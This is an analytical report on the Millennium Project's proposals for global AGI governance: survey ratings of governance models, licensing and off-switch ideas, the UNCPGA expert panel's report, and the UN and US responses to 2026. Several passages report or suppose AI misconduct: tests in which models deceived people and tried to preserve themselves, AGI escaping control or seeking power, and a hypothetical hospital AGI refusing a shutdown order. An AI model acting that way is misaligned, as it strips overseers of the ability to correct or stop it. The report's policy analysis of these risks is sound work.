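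| Model | Published share | High or very high | Low or very low | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransInstitution with narrow AIs as monitors | 51% | 90 of 179 (50%) | 35 (20%) | +31 |
| UN AGI Agency with other UN and trade bodies | 47% | 85 of 184 (46%) | 45 (24%) | +22 |
| Decentralised AGI that no one owns | 45% | 84 of 187 (45%) | 46 (25%) | +20 |
| Most powerful chips in internationally supervised centres | 42% | 75 of 180 (42%) | 64 (36%) | +6 |
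| UN agency with separate ANI and AGI divisions | 41% | 78 of 190 (41%) | 49 (26%) | +15 |

No model had clear majority support. The TransInstitution came closest, with 90 favourable ratings and 89 that were neutral or unfavourable. These figures are not comparable with those for the 41 requirements, which count the top two scores out of 10 rather than the top two of five ratings.

TransInstitution is Glenn's term for a body that governments, businesses, universities, NGOs and international organisations run jointly. In this model it would work with a set of narrow AIs, each checking particular requirements and reporting continually to people in the body and in national agencies. One participant compared handling those reports to one person managing all the world's air traffic. Another doubted that a narrow AI could judge whether an AGI had violated an ethical principle. This objection has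 weakened because the Project counts frontier models as narrow AI and they can now assess complicated behaviour, although a monitor that capable might itself need to be audited.

Glenn had listed seven possible models before the survey. He thought a decentralised TransInstitution might be the most effective and the hardest to establish, and that dividing the work among existing agencies would not be enough. The panel agreed with him in making the TransInstitution its first choice, perhaps because he was right, or because the panel was drawn largely from his network, whose members tend to share his views.

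The second model would put a UN AGI Agency in charge and give some functions to the International Telecommunication Union, the World Trade Organization and the UN Development Programme. Supporters thought countries would trust it more than the alternatives. Critics called the existing institutions slow, bureaucratic and full of competing agendas.

The decentralised model received almost as many favourable ratings, 84 against 85. In this model, AGI would emerge from the interactions of many developers, as on Goertzel's SingularityNET platform, and nobody would own it. Several participants said that this would happen whatever governments did, so some of the ratings may reflect how likely they thought it was. The model also fits badly with licensing, which requires an applicant who can be audited and held responsible. One participant said, "No ownership means no accountability." Another worried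 that free, trustworthy AGIs would have little power compared with those backed by corporations or governments.

Under the supervised chip centres model, a treaty would put the most powerful training and operating chips in a limited number of centres, with equal access rights for every member country. It was the only one of the five models to rely on a physical bottleneck, and the argument for it is that chips are easier to count than programs. Participants objected that it would remove the profit motive, create a tempting target for hackers and leave countries outside the treaty free to build AGI. One argued that a gaming computer would eventually be enough, so guarding the largest centres would achieve little. The model divided the panel more than the others did, with 42% rating it favourably and 36% unfavourably. It ranks fourth on favourable ratings alone, but last when unfavourable ratings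 are also counted.

In the two-division model, a single UN agency would have one division for narrow AI, including frontier models, and another for AGI. It received the smallest share of favourable responses, but much less opposition than the chip centres. Its main difficulty is deciding which division a system belongs to.

### The border between ANI and AGI as a legal line

Forty-nine percent of the panel gave top scores to a clear distinction between governing AGI and governing ANI. In *Why AGI Should be the World's Top Priority*, Glenn says the different kinds of AI have "vastly different" regulatory requirements. Under the licensing scheme, a developer just above the line between ANI and AGI would face a first audit, embedded software and surprise inspections that a developer just below it would avoid, so a company with a borderline product would have good reason to argue that the product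 was narrow.

Participants who commented on the two-division agency warned that the definition might keep changing, that the divisions would compete over responsibilities, and that real systems would be hard to assign to one division or the other. One participant proposed a single division with experts on both kinds of AI, so that staff could settle borderline cases internally. This would avoid disputes between divisions, but a developer would still need to know whether it had to apply for a licence.

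Lambert Hogenhout of the UN Secretariat had raised the same problem in Phase 1. He said nuclear energy and nuclear bombs are clearly different, while AI has many uses and grey areas. In his article, Glenn puts AI agents and general-purpose AI in a "grey area" between narrow and general AI, but doesn't say whether they would need a licence.

The survey's invitations defined AGI differently. Di Berardo's public invitation defined it by its ability to solve novel problems. Glenn's *Invitation to participate in AGI global governance* (2023), a version sent by email, added that AGI "has agency and acts as if it were conscious". Respondents could therefore agree that the law should distinguish AGI from ANI while having different distinctions in mind.

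In *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI* (dw2, 2025), David Wood, who helped write the Phase 1 questions, recounts an exchange about a diagram on pausing AGI that he had posted on social media. A commenter, Bill Trowbridge, argued that the line between AI and AGI is hard to draw, so developers will probably keep improving AI until it becomes AGI. Wood replied that a hard problem is no reason to give up. He now wants a pause on AI that could lead to self-improving AGI, but this still requires a hard distinction, since he lists defining "AGI-capable" research among the difficulties of a pause.

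Governments could regulate particular abilities instead of a general class of systems. Participants in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought that definitions based on benchmarks were poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They preferred to look for systems that could automate much of research and development, work autonomously for long periods or affect military outcomes. Each of these abilities would still need a threshold, but officials could debate it without first deciding whether a system was generally intelligent.

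Lawmakers could also reduce the harm from misclassifying a system by applying rules on manipulation, labelling and deepfakes to narrow AI as well as AGI. Only the costly requirements, such as continuous audits, would then depend on whether a system is classified as AGI. A Phase 2 participant pointed out that security and deepfakes are problems for the whole field of AI.

### The panel's other objections

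Several participants objected to the first step in the licensing process. One could not see what would count as "proof" of alignment, since people cannot even prove each other's values. Another called provable AGI a fantasy. A third thought "safety" too vague to prove, and suggested starting with red lines for obviously unacceptable behaviour, such as self-replication or advising terrorists on bioweapons, and requiring formal proof that a system would not cross them. This demand is more manageable, but tests can show only that a system has not crossed a line so far, and a formal proof would have to account for the system's ability to change itself.

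Participants raised an equally serious objection to restricting the system to non-military AGI. They asked how a civilian agency could control military developers, and one expected AGI to emerge first from unregulated military research. Yet 66% gave top scores to deterring arms races, which a system that exempts military AGI could hardly do. One participant proposed a parallel programme under the UN Security Council. This would involve the relevant governments, but the five permanent members could veto any measure against themselves. The slides in *AGI Governance and the United Nations* (Glenn, 2025) list a separate 2025 panel on AGI and the military with the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of national parliaments.

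Many doubted that the UN could enforce anything. They pointed to its record on nuclear proliferation, land mines and greenhouse gases, and one noted that intercepting chips would require a large expansion of international policing. The Project would leave enforcement mainly to national governments and rely on a shared fear of unregulated AGI. Glenn argues that fear of nuclear war produced agreements during the Cold War and that fear of an AGI race could do the same. Such fear may lead governments to negotiate, but it does not help them detect whether a rival is cheating.

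Some participants preferred incentives. One proposed giving developers who volunteered for monitoring early access to the most advanced chips and research. Another wanted a certification mark that investors, company boards and government buyers would demand. Incentives could persuade companies that want customers, but not the people running a secret military programme.

Others feared that regulation would stifle innovation. Glenn replies that licensing and a UN agency might take years to create and that nothing is stopping innovation in the meantime. This is a good reason to start work now, but it does not address how much the rules would hinder innovation once they took effect.

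The off-switch was the panel's favourite safeguard, but participants warned that an unexpected shutdown could be deadly in a health service, and that an attacker or a careless operator might trigger it. One suggested switching off individual modules instead of the whole AGI. That would help if the faulty part could be separated from the rest. Hospitals and power grids would need backup systems either way.

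Finally, 60% gave top scores to the three laws of robotics that Isaac Asimov devised for his science fiction. One participant dismissed them as a plot device that Asimov himself repeatedly mocked as inadequate. They also conflict with the panel's highest-rated requirement. The first law forbids a robot to harm a person or allow harm through inaction, and it overrides the second, which requires obedience. An AGI running a hospital could therefore refuse an order to shut down because patients might die.

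## The report to the United Nations and what followed

The Millennium Project began lobbying governments within months of finishing Phase 2. In its June 2024 briefing sheet, it asked for an American law to license AGI. NIST, the US standards institute, would prepare simulations to test a system's safety before it received a licence. The Project also wanted a UN resolution under which a "group of the willing" would draft a convention on AI, with one section on ANI and another on AGI.

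### From an open letter to an expert panel

On 9 September 2024 the Project proposed a convention to Philémon Yang, the incoming President of the UN General Assembly, in an open letter with 230 signatories from politics, business and academia. The signatories asked Yang to convene a special session on AGI, where member states would set up the drafting committee. According to The Millennium Project's *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024), the convention could then lead to a specialised agency for AI in all its forms.

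Yang could not have granted this request alone. Under the UN Charter, the Secretary-General calls a special session when the Security Council or a majority of member states asks for one, so the signatories needed the support of either the Council or roughly a hundred governments.

The UN Council of Presidents of the General Assembly (UNCPGA) helped instead. David Wood writes on dw2 that the Council dates from 1992 and consists of all former Presidents of the General Assembly, who meet each year to discuss how to advance the UN's goals and support the current President. He compares it to Britain's House of Lords, which overstates the Council's power, since the Lords can amend and delay legislation. In April 2025 the Council was still hoping for an invitation to attend the Assembly as a permanent observer.

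The Council invited Glenn to speak at its meeting in Seoul in autumn 2024. The meeting's declaration provided for a group to write a statement on AGI for the Assembly's President. In *Mini Trip Report Korea*, Glenn (2024) expected this statement to lead to a special session. The Council then asked him to form and chair the group, which became the High-Level Expert Panel on AGI.

Its nine members served in their personal capacities. Besides Glenn, the best known were Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report; Stuart Russell; and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor and one of the engineers who built Skype. Another member, Lan Xue, chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. The others were Renan Araujo of Brazil, Joon Ho Kwak of South Korea, Mariana Todorova of Bulgaria and José Jaime Villalobos of Costa Rica.

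Xue's participation matters diplomatically because few texts about losing control of AGI carry the names of both a senior Chinese adviser and leading Western researchers. But the panel was not set up to examine the question impartially. Todorova heads the Project's Bulgarian Node. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which had helped fund Phase 1, and Villalobos works there. The terms of reference instructed the panel to "stress the urgency" of the issue. They also described a special session as probably the fastest and most cost-effective way to start a global dialogue, and the panel went on to recommend one.

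### The standing of the panel's report

A record fourteen former Presidents attended the Council's meeting in Bratislava on 8 and 9 April 2025. They welcomed the panel's interim report and asked their chairman, Han Seung-soo of South Korea, to send the final version to the Assembly's President "for consideration and further action". AGI took up one paragraph of their declaration, after much longer passages on Gaza, Ukraine and the choice of the next Secretary-General.

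Slovakia had hosted the meeting. In *Letter dated 22 April 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i*, Galbavy (2025) asked the UN on Slovakia's behalf to circulate the former Presidents' declaration, not the panel's report, as an Assembly document. Circulating a text shares it with member states without implying that they agree with it.

The panel released the report on 28 May 2025, after submitting it to the President of the General Assembly. Nine individuals had written it for a council of former officials, and its subtitle, "Urgent Considerations for the UN General Assembly", correctly presents it as advice to the Assembly. Neither the General Assembly nor the Security Council had adopted any of it, but some news outlets took it for a statement by the UN. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* opens by saying that the United Nations has issued a warning,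 and Oneindia's *UN Flags Risks Of Advancing Human-Like AI, Calls For Urgent Action* makes the same mistake. The Millennium Project has added to the confusion by offering briefings on "the UN AGI report" on its website and by elsewhere calling the panel the "UN High-Level AGI Expert Panel".

### The panel's case for action

The panel made the same argument Glenn had been making since 2021, but with a shorter timeline. All its members thought AGI might arrive before 2030. Companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build it and increasingly using their best models to speed up AI research, while competition pushed them to put capability ahead of safety. National and international rules would take years to establish, so the panel argued that governments had to start at once.

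UNCPGA's report lists six outcomes to prevent:

- **Irreversible consequences.** AGI systems connected to infrastructure could escape human control, with no way to restore it.
- **Weapons of mass destruction.** AGI could help states or terrorists to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or direct large swarms of autonomous weapons.
- **Attacks on infrastructure.** Criminals or terrorists could use AGI against power grids, banks, transport and hospitals.
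- **Concentrated power.** A few countries, companies or elite groups could monopolise AGI, causing mass unemployment and weakening democracy, and conflict over it could lead to war.
- **Existential risks.** An AGI could develop its own goals and seek the power to pursue them.
- **Lost benefits.** Humanity could miss out on cures for cancer, an end to poverty and faster scientific discovery.

The items on the list overlap. The irreversible consequences and the existential risks both come mainly from loss of control, and the lost benefits would result from handling the other problems badly.

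As evidence that people could lose control of AGI, the panel cites tests in which existing models deceived people and tried to preserve themselves. These tests show that a model can behave this way in certain conditions, but they provide little evidence of how often a more capable system would do so in use, or whether people could stop it. The panel is fairly careful here, and calls an uncontrollable AGI plausible rather than likely. The danger of concentrated power is less speculative, since people could abuse an AGI that did exactly what they told it to do.

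### What the panel recommended

The panel wanted the General Assembly to hold a session specifically on AGI, at which member states would discuss four further proposals.

The first is a Global AGI Observatory, which would track research and give governments early warning of security problems. It would draw on the UN's planned scientific panel on AI and on UNESCO's method for assessing how prepared a country is for AI. This is probably the easiest proposal to accept, because no state would have to give anything up. But the report does not explain how the observatory would learn about models that companies have not released, and if it tracked only released models, its warnings could come late. The OECD may do part of this work anyway, since Glenn reported in November 2025 that it was going to create indicators of progress towards AGI.

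The panel also proposed an international system to identify best practices and certify the security, development and use of AGI. Certifiers would verify that a system is aligned with human values, remains under control and does not deceive people. But the panel itself warned that leading developers have no viable proposal for preventing the risks with high confidence, and certifiers are unlikely to be able to prove that an AGI is safe if its developers do not know how to make it so. Early certificates could confirm that a company had followed good practice, which would be useful but much less reassuring than proof of safety.

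A UN Framework Convention on AGI would set shared objectives and leave the details to flexible protocols. It would define tiers of risk, with stronger international action at each higher tier, ranging from standards and licensing to joint research facilities for the riskiest AGI. It would also set red lines or tripwires for development. Framework conventions let countries commit before settling the hardest questions, but settling those questions can take a long time. Countries adopted the UN's climate convention in 1992 and the Paris Agreement 23 years later.

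Finally, the panel asked for a study, ideally expedited, of whether a UN AGI Agency would be feasible. It mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency as a possible model but warned that AGI would be far more complex to govern than nuclear energy.

These proposals are much less specific than the licensing scheme the Project put to its Phase 2 panel a year and a half earlier.

| Subject | Phase 2 | UNCPGA panel's report |
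|---|---|---|
| UN AGI Agency | Certifies countries' licensing procedures | A study of whether to create one |
| National licences | The basis of the scheme | One measure that a convention might require |
| Early warning | Of ASI | Of AI security problems, through an observatory |
| Treaty | Compliance with a UN convention | A framework convention with risk tiers and red lines |
| Checks after approval | Embedded audit software, surprise inspections, user logs | None specified |
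| Shutdown | An off-switch that the AGI cannot disable | None specified |
| Enforcement | National penalties, including control of offenders' chips and electricity | Incentives to comply, with no details |
| TransInstitution | The highest-rated of the five global models | Not mentioned |
| Military AGI | Outside the scheme | No stated exemption, but no specific measures |

The report's length and audience explain some of this. It has eight pages of argument and was meant to persuade diplomats to hold a meeting, so a specification for audit software would have been out of place. A feasibility study is also easier to vote for than an agency, and many Phase 2 participants had doubted that the UN could enforce anything.

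The loss of continuing checks is more serious. Glenn had insisted on them because an AGI might change after the authorities approved it, and the panel itself was worried about self-improving systems. A certification system that examined an AGI only once would miss any later changes. States could add repeated checks in a protocol, but the recommendations do not require them to.

The vaguer design is better in one respect. The open letter had asked for a convention in two sections, which would have made the boundary between ANI and AGI a legal one. With several tiers of risk, the requirements could rise gradually, and less would depend on whether a borderline system counted as AGI.

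In November 2025 Glenn wanted national licensing and an international agency in place within three years. That would be ambitious for the treaty alone.

### Five scenarios to 2035

While the panel worked, the Project was also writing Phase 3 of its study. In July 2024 it announced first drafts of five scenarios by Glenn, Ben Goertzel, Mariana Todorova, David Wood and José Cordeiro (The Millennium Project, 2024). It published the finished versions in *Future AI–AGI* on 15 August 2026.

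Di Berardo summarises what each scenario assumes about governance. In "Humanity Gets Lucky", countries cooperate early, although the title suggests that cooperation may not be enough without luck. "ASI Awakens" relies on decentralised governance models. In "Robotto-san Becomes Prime Minister", institutions evolve and integrate rights, presumably including rights for AIs. "UN AGI Governance" gives the UN the leading role in a multi-level system, which makes it the closest to the panel's recommendations. In "Too Little, Too Late", institutions fail.

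Wood (2024), published in *Dateline*, seems to be an early version of that last scenario, since its opening chapter has the same title. The narrator is the only AI to survive a catastrophe that has wiped out humanity. It recalls warnings that people ignored, from the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 to the crashes of two Boeing 737 Max aircraft. In the story, the UN holds a huge assembly on AI in 2025, but delegates talk about justice, bias and jobs, and spend little time on the dangers of the next generation of models.

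Safety advocates in the story obtain pledges that an independent licensing body will audit advanced AI before its release and that work on remote shutdown mechanisms will continue. Politicians sign without much conviction. Several secretive developers, with far more money than the advocates, stay outside the agreement, and one of them builds superintelligence first. Licensing fails here because it restrains only the people who take part, a problem that Phase 2 participants had raised about military programmes.

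Wood also blames an "unnecessary definitional gulf" between narrow and general AI. Different groups are responsible for the safety of each, so they work separately and miss dangers that do not fit the division. Wood is one of the Project's scenario authors, and this criticism applies to the Project's own categories. It also applies to a two-part convention and to the Phase 2 proposal for a UN agency with separate ANI and AGI divisions.

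A scenario can show how a policy might fail, but not how likely that is. Wood calls his scenario "self-unfulfilling", meaning he hopes readers will act to prevent it.

### How the UN and governments responded

In August 2025, the General Assembly created a body of experts to help countries make decisions about AI and provided for an annual global dialogue on governance, according to Arab News' *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel* (2025). These measures were not specific to AGI. States had already called for both in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, before Glenn's panel existed, so neither was a response to the panel's report.

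Glenn and Todorova went to New York that September to press for a special session. *Mini Trip Report* (Glenn, 2025) describes talks with the former Presidents about carrying out the recommendations, and a dinner with the Assembly's new President, Annalena Baerbock, where they discussed AGI and the idea that the new scientific panel should have a working group on it. Baerbock launched the global dialogue that week. Her speech, *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly* (Baerbock, 2025), presented AI as following the printing press, the Industrial Revolution and the internet, then described existing uses such as detecting rare cancers.

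Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI, although it had proposed one of the Assembly's two resolutions on AI the year before. Many of the leading developers are American, so a UN licensing system without US support would not cover many of the systems that most concern Glenn.

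The scientific panel did not give AGI the attention Glenn wanted either, even though Bengio became its co-chair. Glenn's slides of May 2026 quote Bengio as saying that the panel has no AGI working group, although one group covers misalignment and related security and safety issues. Bengio said most members were much more worried about current harms, inequality, human rights, the environment and the Global South. Both industry-affiliated members and ordinary academics had pushed back against what they considered hypothetical. Bengio expected the panel's report to mention deception by AI, but not the loss of control it might cause.

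This resembles the UN assembly in Wood's story, except that Bengio accepts that the other issues matter. Glenn's report also listed concentration of power among its six dangers, so the two panels agree on more than the missing working group suggests. They disagree mainly about whether loss of control is supported well enough to include in a scientific assessment.

The scientific panel presented its preliminary report in July 2026, shortly before the first global dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026) lists seven areas, including the trajectory of AI, the economy, security and human rights, but none of them is devoted to AGI. However, the panel's leaders also spoke about more than current harms. The United Nations' page about the report quotes the other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, as saying that the risks to societies, security and "our species"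 are too high.

### Progress on the special session and Glenn's other proposals

Supporters have kept asking for a special session, including in an open letter published through the Club of Rome, an international think tank, and discussed in *A Necessary Precaution* (Fucsko, 2026). Member states do not seem to have requested one. In May 2026 Glenn still listed such a request under "For Discussion", next to whether to send more Club of Rome letters. The Project would have good reason to publicise a request, but its October post about the study does not mention one. Neither does *AI/AGI Diplomacy and Great Power Rivalry* (Di Berardo, 2026), a 2 December notice about Glenn's next public discussion of AGI.

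Glenn's other proposals from May were at an early stage too. Villalobos was leading the Future of Life Institute's work on a draft treaty on AI and AGI. Glenn also suggested a resolution to set up a "Committee of the Willing" to study whether an agency was feasible, a smaller task than drafting a convention, which the 2024 letter had proposed for such a committee.

He also wanted the Inter-Parliamentary Union to form a committee to write model national laws for licensing AGI. The advantage of this route is that a parliament can pass a licensing law without waiting for a treaty. According to Glenn's November 2025 slides, the Union and 70 parliamentary delegations agreed in September 2023 to cooperate on AGI regulations. The committee to draft them was still only a proposal nearly three years after that agreement.

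Glenn was more optimistic in a conversation recorded on 7 July 2026. The Millennium Project's *Global AGI governance and the synthetic society* (2026) reports that he described progress towards a UN-brokered agreement on AI and quiet moves towards a regulatory agreement between the United States and China, but the announcement gives no details of either. An agreement between those two countries could matter more than a special session because it would cover many of the leading developers, but it would leave most of the world without the say that Glenn's panel wanted it to have.
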